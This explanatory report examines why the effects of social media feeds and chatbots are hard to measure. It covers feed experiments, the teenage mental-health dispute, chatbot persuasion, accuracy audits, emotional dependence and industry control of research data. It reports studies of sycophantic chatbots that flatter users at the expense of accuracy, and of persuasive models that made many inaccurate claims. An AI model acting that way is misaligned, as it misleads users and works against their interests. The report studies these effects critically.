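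A hypothetical example shows how a study can miss a lasting effect. Suppose people score 50 on a scale of political hostility before they join a platform. Over two years, its ranked feed leads them to follow angrier accounts, and their score rises to 55 and stays there. Researchers then switch half of them to a chronological feed for three months.

| Group | Before joining | Start of study | End of study |
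|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps ranked feed | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Switches to chronological feed | 50 | 55 | 55 |

Both groups finish at the same level, so the researchers report no effect, even though the feed raised everyone's hostility by five points. An effect that faded slowly would be almost as hard to detect. If 95% of it survived each month, the switched group would end at 50 + 5 × 0.95³ = 54.3 after three months. The difference between the groups would be 0.7 points, about a seventh of the real effect, and a survey could easily miss it.

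A study of people who had never used the ranked feed could find the full five points. That is roughly what happened on X, but there are fewer such people every year.

Hysteresis can also explain away any null result from a switch-off study. If the algorithm had never affected anyone, every score in the table would be 50, and switching it off would still produce no change. A claim of hysteresis therefore needs support from a switch-on study. For affective polarisation it has none, because Gauthier and colleagues found no change from switching the algorithm on or off.

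**Collective outcomes** are results that arise from people's influence on one another. In an experiment on Facebook, some American users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The feature led to about 60,000 extra votes among those users and another 280,000 among their friends. An ordinary comparison of individuals would have missed the friends' votes, which were more than four-fifths of the total.

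Ranking may also change what people post. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages and teaches people what spreads, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that found a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed part of it to the approval that uncivil tweets received. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers does not change the politicians' incentives.

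**Feedback** means that an effect can grow, shrink or reverse over time. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and put on weight, so a two-week trial would suggest that smoking is good for them. Feeds also have feedback loops. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports researchers' suggestion that X shows people posts they disagree with because people reply to argue, and X's software counts those replies as engagement.

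The timing of a study can matter as much as its length. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if every user got a chronological feed. Engagement falls by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but it rises in about a third of the months. A month-long experiment could therefore find an increase even though the average effect is a decrease.

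**Interference** occurs when one participant's treatment affects another participant's outcome. Someone with a chronological feed still sees what friends share, much of which those friends found through their own ranked feeds. The experiment therefore compares people who get ranked content directly with people who get some of it through friends, and these two groups differ less than they would if one lived in a world with ranking and the other in a world without it.

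Researchers can reduce interference by randomising whole clusters of friends together. Platforms have known about interference for decades and developed this method to test their own features, but the academics who worked with Meta randomised individuals.

These obstacles can also inflate the estimate. Experiments showed that Community Notes, the corrections that users write, reduce the sharing of false posts. But other researchers modelled how posts spread and predicted that the notes would make little difference to what people saw, because influential accounts reach most of their audience before a note appears. Observations of the real platform matched this prediction.

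These obstacles mean that a null result rules out less than it appears to, but they do not show that a large effect exists. Researchers who expected large effects and researchers who expected none could both keep their earlier views.

### The dispute over teenagers

The debate about teenagers' mental health has most of the same difficulties. Researchers broadly agree that teenagers who use social media heavily are more likely to be depressed, but not on how strong the association is or whether social media causes the depression.

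Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, believes that social media has harmed millions of young people. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, which sets out his argument, relies on a survey of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to have symptoms serious enough to count as depression as those who used it for less than an hour. Among girls, the ratio was 2.65.

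Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists at Cambridge and Oxford, gave a much less alarming figure in 2019. They calculated from surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Haidt objects that such analyses understate the association he is concerned about because they combine social media with email and television, and girls with boys.

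Some of the gap comes from the choice of statistic. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, of whom 100 are heavy users (invented figures again).

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heavy users | 20 | 80 |
| 900 others | 90 | 810 |

Heavy users have twice the risk of depression, 20% against 10%. But the correlation between heavy use and depression is just under 0.10, which when squared means that heavy use explains only 0.9% of the variation in depression. The same table therefore supports a headline about doubled risk and one about an effect of less than 1%. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 10 of the 110 cases of depression, which is not an epidemic but is not trivial either.

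Neither figure establishes a cause. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, made this point in a critical 2024 review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, where she argued that hundreds of studies had found no association, or small or mixed ones, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or differently. In reply, Haidt cites studies that follow the same children over time. In one large American dataset, increases in social media use predicted later increases in depression, but earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. He accepts that other studies find influence in both directions.

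Christopher Ferguson, another sceptical psychologist, writes in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026) that time on social media predicts "basically zero" once researchers control for neuroticism and for family and school environment. Such controls are necessary, but they can remove part of a real effect. If heavy use causes arguments at home, for example, a study that controls for family environment will not count the harm those arguments do.

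In most of these experiments, researchers ask people to take a break from social media. Haidt cites a 2025 analysis that pooled 32 such trials and found that using social media less reduced symptoms such as anxiety and depression. But *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four newer experiments on more than 870 young adults, which found no benefit from a daily limit of 30 or 60 minutes. Most of the participants who were asked to cut down exceeded their limit, so these experiments are better evidence about the effect of telling people to use social media less than about the effect of using it less.

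The obstacles above apply to these trials almost unchanged. A week without Instagram cannot undo years of use, and may be unpleasant for someone with a compulsive habit. A teenager who leaves while her friends stay may miss out, whereas if they all left together they might see more of one another. Both problems would lead a trial to understate the harm. Participants also know that they are taking a break, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do, which would overstate the harm. The trials that Haidt describes also recruited mostly young adults, while the argument is about teenagers.

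Researchers have tried to get around these limits by studying whole populations. Haidt points to studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health among young people where fast internet arrived earlier. Such studies capture effects on groups of friends, but their results may also reflect the games, pornography and streaming video that broadband brought. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre compared the spread of Facebook with well-being in 72 countries and found no evidence of widespread harm, though a national average could hide damage to a minority of girls.

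Australia's social media ban for under-16s applies to whole groups of friends at once, which should reduce interference, but it leaves no comparable Australians outside the ban. In *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) discuss a Stanford report on how young people were doing after three months. So many under-16s were still using the platforms at that point that researchers would have learned little even from a perfect comparison.

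Orben's position has become harder to place on either side of the debate. With Przybylski and others, she reported in 2022 that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages, around 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. An average across all teenagers would obscure this pattern. With Bak-Coleman, she has also argued that short experiments on individuals can miss harms. They suggest asking narrower questions than whether social media is bad for young people, such as whether engagement-based ranking leads teenagers to use it more than is healthy.

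Social media probably leaves some heavy users worse off, girls more than boys. The evidence supports this modest version of Haidt's claim better than the strong version, that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression. No trial of individuals could settle the strong version, because it is about a whole generation.

### Where randomised experiments remain the best evidence

Experiments work well when they measure effects on individuals that hardly depend on how other people are treated. A trial in which adults gave up Facebook for a month can help another adult decide whether to do the same, because she too would be taking a break while everyone else kept using it. For the same reason, the trial is poor evidence about Facebook's effects on society.

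Feed experiments are also the best way to find out what a ranking formula shows people. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built three feeds for the social network Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 users to them for eight weeks. The feed that ranked posts by engagement showed people more political content and more moral outrage, according to Northwestern IPR. The researchers had written the algorithms themselves, so nobody could change one during the study without their knowledge.

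Experiments can also compare one realistic design with another. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative feeds slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. Such comparisons are useful to a company or a regulator even if nobody ever works out how ranking affected American politics. They expect a larger effect on polarisation if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, because people who post would adapt to it and it would reach phones as well as desktop browsers. Only a platform could test that properly, by giving the new feed to some whole networks of friends and withholding it from others for long enough to see a difference.

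## Are the effects of chatbots easier to measure?

Researchers can test a chatbot on one person at a time, without needing whole networks of friends, and by late 2026 several teams had done so in large randomised trials. This makes a chatbot's effects on its user easier to measure than those of a feed. A chatbot's effects on other people, and rare harms such as suicide, remain hard to measure.

### Which obstacles remain?

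Interference is much weaker for chatbots, because making one participant's chatbot more flattering does not change another's. Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, points out that researchers who build an experimental social network must get everyone's friends to join it, whereas an experimental chatbot needs only one user. People do talk to chatbots about their partners and colleagues, so Masiello, whose firm works for several chatbot companies, is too optimistic in arguing that chat logs involve only the user. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel can harm the other person, who may never have used it. A trial that surveys only users will miss this harm.

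Researchers can also change a chatbot's behaviour without the company's help, most simply by giving the same model different instructions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) instead altered the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, a model anyone can download, to turn its friendliness up or down in small steps. Nobody outside the study could change the model halfway through, as Facebook changed its feed during a 2020 experiment. But the model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results may not carry over exactly.

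Commercial chatbots change every few months, sometimes without changing their names. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o released less than eight months apart. The newer one shifted people's opinions 3.5 points further on a 100-point scale, and its rate of accurate factual claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. By the time researchers publish a long trial, the company has often replaced the model they tested.

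Effects that persist after people stop using chatbots are still hard to measure, though some effects do seem to reverse. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they were paid to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Switching off the ranking algorithm on Facebook or X had no comparable effect on political attitudes. However, two weeks is too short to revive a lapsed friendship, so a trial like this could miss the most lasting effects.

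People who have never used a chatbot are becoming rare, especially among the young. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by the regulator Ofcom in which four in five British teenagers were already using generative AI. Adults are further behind, with about half of Americans reporting in a 2026 survey that they used chatbots, according to the NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Researchers could still give chatbots to some of the people who don't use them, but they probably differ from early adopters.

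Trials of individuals also miss collective effects, which could be large because so many people use the same few models. A model that has the wrong election date may give it to everyone who asks, whereas friends give varied advice and make different mistakes. Chatbots may also weaken the sources they draw on. The *Financial Times* has reported a 25% to 30% fall in readers arriving from search engines, which some publishers blame partly on AI tools that answer questions directly. If newspapers cut their reporting as a result, people who never use a chatbot will also be less well informed, so comparing users with non-users won't show the loss.

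### Persuasion

Persuasion is probably the best-measured effect of chatbots. In 2025 experiments later published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

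On average, the conversations shifted opinion by 9.4 points. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. About 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

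Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that chatbots beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. When the researchers made a chatbot write messages as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

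When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A 1.9-point shift is still notable for a single conversation of about 15 minutes, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a study that measured opinions only at the end of the conversation would have overstated the lasting effect almost sevenfold.

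It is much less clear how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary life. In these trials, researchers paid participants to talk about politics with a model instructed to change their minds, whereas most people who open ChatGPT want help with a task. As with vaccine stories on Facebook, the total effect depends on exposure as well as persuasiveness. The trials give a good estimate of how persuasive one conversation is, but researchers have no comparable estimate of how many such conversations happen.

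A small lasting effect could matter if it always went in the same direction. The 2026 paper warns that the companies behind the leading models could skew public debate by deciding which positions their models will defend, even if every political campaign had equal access to the models. No experiment on individuals can show whether this has happened.

### Accuracy

Accuracy should be easier to measure than persuasion, because researchers can test it without recruiting participants. They put the same questions to several chatbots and check the answers. But they still have to decide what counts as an error, and their results depend on that decision, as they did in studies of misinformation.

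The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits so far. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. That share falls to 20% if only accuracy problems are counted, and rises to 81% if minor problems of every kind are included. The most common fault was poor sourcing, such as citing a page that did not support the claim. It affected 31% of answers overall and 72% of Gemini's.

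The share of answers with problems also depends on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The journalists also asked the chatbots to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users do. So 45% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots mislead people about the news. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

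These results also became outdated quickly. In the BBC's part of the audit, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in an earlier round that the BBC published in February 2025.

Questions about how to vote leave less room for argument, because they have official answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots before the 2026 American midterm elections, McQue reported. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

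Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Like the dispute over Facebook's emergency measures, this one is about whether researchers tested the product that people normally use. It is easier to resolve because anyone can put the same questions to the public version of Claude, at least until Anthropic updates it.

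An error rate still doesn't measure harm, since a wrong deadline keeps someone from voting only if they act on it. Many people may act on errors without checking, because just over a third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. But neither audit looked for people who had been misled.

### Emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one of the first large trials of how chatbots affect loneliness and dependence, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The differences between these groups were small and mixed. For example, people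 assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier afterwards than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

The trial's most worrying result was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers allowed for their loneliness and dependence at the start. But participants chose how long to spend with it rather than being assigned a time at random, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it. Studies of social media and teenage depression have the same problem. Every participant also used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

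Kirk and colleagues dealt with the first of these problems by randomising the behaviour that worried them. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to a version of the model that was either warm and tried to form a relationship or cool and formal. The warm versions were at first more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but by only 4 points by the twentieth conversation. People who used them felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. They were no more or less lonely, depressed or anxious.

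The researchers were particularly concerned about people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Of all participants, 23% showed this pattern, with one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one. The pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but it is not a clinical diagnosis. The result also suggests why short tests can mislead a company, since a single conversation would have shown the chatbot's initial appeal but not the attachment that developed later.

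Other trials have studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. After three weeks, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people.

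The trial by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to comparing life with and without a chatbot. It randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The difference remained two weeks after people could use AI again. General well-being did not change.

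This result is surprising because most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead, for example with a recipe. If so, ChatGPT may have been replacing small everyday contacts that people had not thought of as social.

The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because about 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, and participants knew which group they were in. An earlier trial found nothing similar. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), it assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for three weeks, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

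Researchers who observe companion users, rather than running experiments, tend to report worse outcomes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, found that sustained companionship with an AI predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The companionship may be the cause, but people who are already withdrawing from others may also be the most likely to keep using a companion.

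The trials so far suggest that a chatbot's personality affects how attached people become, and that average effects on loneliness over a few weeks are small. In each trial, the change in what people used lasted at most four weeks, and a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people.

### Users in crisis

The most serious allegation is that chatbots drive some users to psychosis or suicide. The most widely cited figures on such users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still used OpenAI's estimate for attachment.

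These percentages look tiny, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to heise online, in *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*. The number showing signs of suicidal planning was therefore:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The same calculation gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Software that looks for something this rare will raise many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. To use invented figures, suppose that 0.10% of users, or 800,000 people, were planning suicide and that the software caught 80% of them. If it also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag about 640,000 real cases and 560,000 false ones. The total would again be 1.2 million, but nearly half of those people would not have been planning suicide.

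Even a perfect count could not show whether ChatGPT had affected these people, because some of any 800 million people will be suicidal in a given week, whatever software they use. The table shows three hypothetical situations that would produce the same count.

| Effect of ChatGPT | Suicidal users if ChatGPT did not exist | Change due to ChatGPT | Number OpenAI would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 0 | 1.2 million |
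| Harmful | 1.1 million | +100,000 | 1.2 million |
| Helpful | 1.3 million | −100,000 | 1.2 million |

The last two rows differ by 200,000 people a week, and OpenAI's figures are compatible with either. Studying only the users who came to harm doesn't solve the problem. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of such users' conversations, which found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Without the same figure for users who came to no harm, we can't tell whether sycophancy caused the harm.

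A randomised trial could measure a chatbot's effect on suicidal planning, but it would have to be very large. In a trial the size of Kirk and colleagues', about three people would show signs of such planning in a given week. Suppose a safer version of a chatbot cut the weekly rate by a fifth, from 0.15% to 0.12%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. No university could recruit that many, but OpenAI could run the trial on less than 0.1% of its users by releasing an update to a random group first.

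OpenAI's published results measure the quality of its chatbot's replies, not how many users recovered, sought help or came to harm. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its own standards by 65% in conversations about suicide. Clinicians also preferred the new replies, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI has since called it a difficult, long-term challenge to recognise risks that only become clear over time, partly because the signs may be spread across many messages.

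### Will researchers repeat the mistakes they made with screens?

Mansfield and colleagues think that research on AI and young people is likely to go wrong in the same ways as research on social media. They examined 25 prominent reviews of the social media research and found that most of the underlying studies could not show cause and effect. Many relied on young people's own estimates of their screen time, which are inaccurate and combine very different activities. Researchers also measured "mental health" in so many ways that their results were hard to compare, and they rarely studied poorer countries.

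Hours of AI use could be an even worse measure than screen time. An hour of help with algebra and an hour of romantic role play would count the same, and AI is increasingly part of other apps, where users may not notice it. Mansfield and colleagues recommend that researchers first find out how children actually use AI, then study specific uses with better data, such as logs that users donate. They warn that researchers could otherwise be "back to square one" in ten years.

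Their account of the past is contested. Przybylski, one of the co-authors, has long been sceptical of claims that social media causes widespread harm, and he and another co-author were contributing to a research collaboration involving Meta. Deakin University's *Children, social media and mental health* (2026) describes a newer review of 153 studies that followed children over time. The review found consistent links between heavier use of digital media and depression, self-harm and poorer school results. Such studies improve on a single survey, but they don't rule out other causes.

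The newer chatbot research on adults has avoided several of these faults. The trials described above randomly assigned people to conditions, and most of the researchers published their plans in advance. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension to check whether participants had really stopped using ChatGPT. They also found some support for Mansfield's complaint about measuring time. People who had held an account for longer benefited more from giving up AI, but the benefit was unrelated to how many minutes a day they had used it.

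All of the large trials recruited only adults, although 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for personal support, according to figures that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. Few ethics boards would let researchers give a 14-year-old a chatbot designed to encourage attachment. Researchers will therefore probably rely on surveys that compare heavy and light users, which could lead to the same argument about chatbots that followed Haidt's claims about social media.

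### Which disputes can researchers settle?

Researchers can settle disputes about what a particular chatbot does, such as whether it gives the right polling date, whether one version is more persuasive than another, and whether a warmer personality makes adults more attached to it over a month. They will have to repeat the work as models change, but each repeat takes weeks, not years. If a regulator wanted to ban a specific design, such as a companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay, a trial could show in advance what adults would gain or lose.

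Very large trials could also settle, at least partly, whether chatbots cause suicides or psychosis, but only if companies run them or let others run them. Until then, critics can cite the 1.2 million people as evidence of harm, and defenders can cite the same people as evidence of how many people in distress ChatGPT has a chance to help.

The disputes most likely to recur are about effects on whole societies and generations. If teenage loneliness rises over the next decade, some researchers will blame chatbots and others will point to social media, the economy or changes in how teenagers answer surveys. By then, few teenagers will have grown up without chatbots, and those few will be unusual in other ways. Researchers could prepare by recording how lonely teenagers are and how they use chatbots now, while about one in five still does not use them.

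## Who controls the evidence about platforms and chatbots?

OpenAI could test whether making ChatGPT safer reduces the number of users who plan suicide, but nobody outside the company can make it run that test or publish the result. Researchers have been in the same position with social media for most of its history. The companies whose products they study hold the data and are also a major source of research funding.

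Even the facts about a single user can be hard to get. Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2017, and a coroner found that the negative effects of online content had contributed. Her father had her phone, but Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* reports that technology companies took years to give the coroner's court the data about her final months.

### Shaping the record without fraud

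*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company can distort the scientific record even if every paper it publishes or funds is honest.

The simplest way for a company to control the evidence is to leave a finding unpublished. Scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. They are also likely to notice harm early, because platforms routinely record their users' behaviour. Four Meta staff members gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on children's safety in virtual reality. They also said its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletion of data would have been to protect minors' privacy.

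A company can also publish only its successes. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts at once, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from Facebook about a measure that failed. If a company tried 40 measures that did nothing, about one would look beneficial by chance at the usual statistical threshold, and publishing only that result would mislead readers even if every number were accurate.

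A study's design also matters, including its rule for what counts as a finding. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. In the 2020 election research with Meta, some people gave up Facebook before the vote, which reduced votes for Donald Trump by an estimated 2.6% (p = 0.015).

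However, the researchers had measured many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, the probability that at least one passes the threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The researchers corrected for this and got an adjusted figure, q, of 0.076. The table shows how the same result would fare under rules that Meta's researchers had used in studies of Facebook's benefits.

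| Rule | Where researchers used it | Figure to compare | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.1 | Benefits to well-being | 0.015 | Yes |
| p below 0.05 | Benefits to voter turnout | 0.015 | Yes |
| q below 0.05 | Possible harms around the 2020 election | 0.076 | No |

The correction was good practice, and the complaint is that studies of benefits did not use it. But the well-being study dates from 2010 and the election study from 2024, and statistical standards became stricter in between. Academics also had the final say over the election papers, so the inconsistency may not reflect any decision by Meta.

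Funding can work similarly. A company can pay researchers who already prefer topics or methods that suit it, then leave them alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider research on user behaviour, such as how to discourage people from sharing false headlines, convenient for companies because it draws attention away from the ranking system.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for industry ties, meaning recent employment by, funding from or joint work with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found a tie for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20%. Among papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. When the journal named a paper's academic editor, that editor had recent ties in about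 a third of cases.

This definition of a tie is broad. The *Nature* review by Budak and colleagues would meet it because its coauthor Rothschild works at Microsoft Research, though his job there is public and doesn't make the review wrong. The topics are more suggestive, since ties were unusually common in papers about sharing misinformation and unusually rare in papers about how platforms themselves work. Selective funding would produce this pattern, but companies may simply have funded work on the problem that the public was asking them to fix.

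### Project Mercury

The clearest allegation that Meta buried a finding comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. The brief argues one side of the case and quotes internal documents selectively. Those documents were not public when the lawyers filed it, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

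In late 2019, Meta designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. Meta and the survey firm Nielsen planned to combine surveys with Meta's logs and data from participants' phones. In a pilot, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

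Meta then stopped the project and internally blamed the "existing media narrative" about the company for biasing the participants. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether that could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that had known cigarettes were bad and kept it to themselves.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different account, quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025). He said the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects, in which people who believe Facebook is bad for them feel better because they have stopped using it. He said it could not, so Meta ended the study, and added that the result matched public research.

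Both sides agree that Meta ran the pilot, that participants reported feeling better and that Meta went no further. They disagree about why it stopped and what the result meant. Meta's scientific objection is reasonable, and it also applies to other trials of giving up social media. But outsiders can't tell whether expectations explain all of the improvement, because neither account gives the number of participants, the size of the effect or the results for people who had no strong views about Facebook. Meta could have published those figures along with its doubts. If the pilot only repeated what was already public, as Stone says, publishing them would have done the company little harm.

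The brief also alleges that Meta lied to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked Meta whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression, and asked the same about anxiety. Meta answered "No" to both questions. Project Mercury alone does not prove that those answers were false, because the brief does not describe the pilot as a study of teenage girls. The lawyers cite internal research from 2019 in which young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression, but this shows what the young people believed, not a measured correlation.

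The brief also discusses "problematic use", which Meta defined roughly as frequent loss of control or guilt combined with damage to sleep, relationships or work. Meta published an estimate that at most 3.1% of American Facebook users had the problem, based on a 2018 survey of 20,000 people. The brief calls this misleading because the same survey classed another 55% as mild cases. In 2019, Meta revised its questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and got 12.5%, four times the published maximum. The new questions or countries may explain the increase, but the lawyers say Meta never disclosed the second figure, so people relying on the first could not take it into account.

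In August 2026, a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The analyst said a famous leak had shown that such work would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". Companies do have an incentive to avoid studying harm, because the research creates evidence that can leak or be used by people who want to sue them.

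A law that forced companies to publish their research results could make them even less willing to do the research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that companies should at least have to disclose what experiments they run, as medical researchers do in trial registries. Under such a rule, outsiders would have known in 2020 that Project Mercury existed and had stopped.

### How researchers lost access

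In the mid-2010s, most platforms let researchers download posts in bulk through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. They cut back this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. The privacy problem was real, but the restrictions kept growing, as Belli recounts.

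- **2021.** Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how advertisers targeted political messages.
- **2023.** Twitter ended free API access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. It told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report.
- **2024.** Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

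Official partnerships were not a reliable substitute. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data. They had produced several papers before learning that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. There is no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the researchers had nothing to check the data against.

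American researchers also came under political and legal pressure. Republicans in Congress accused some of them of helping the government and platforms censor conservatives, and in 2023 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed records from universities. The same year, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported a rise in hate speech after Elon Musk bought the company. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, but the group had to spend time and money defending itself.

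In April 2025, the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research, began cancelling grants for work on misinformation. Even before that, public money was scarce compared with what companies had. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put federal grants for misinformation research at $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Most of that presumably went on building products, but 1% of it would be $438 million, more than the federal grants for all four years.

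### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to give researchers data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to minors. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets the project and sends the request to the company.

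Under this system, a company can't choose the researchers or questions it likes. In the 2020 election project, by contrast, the experiments needed Meta's approval. Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, called this "independence by permission".

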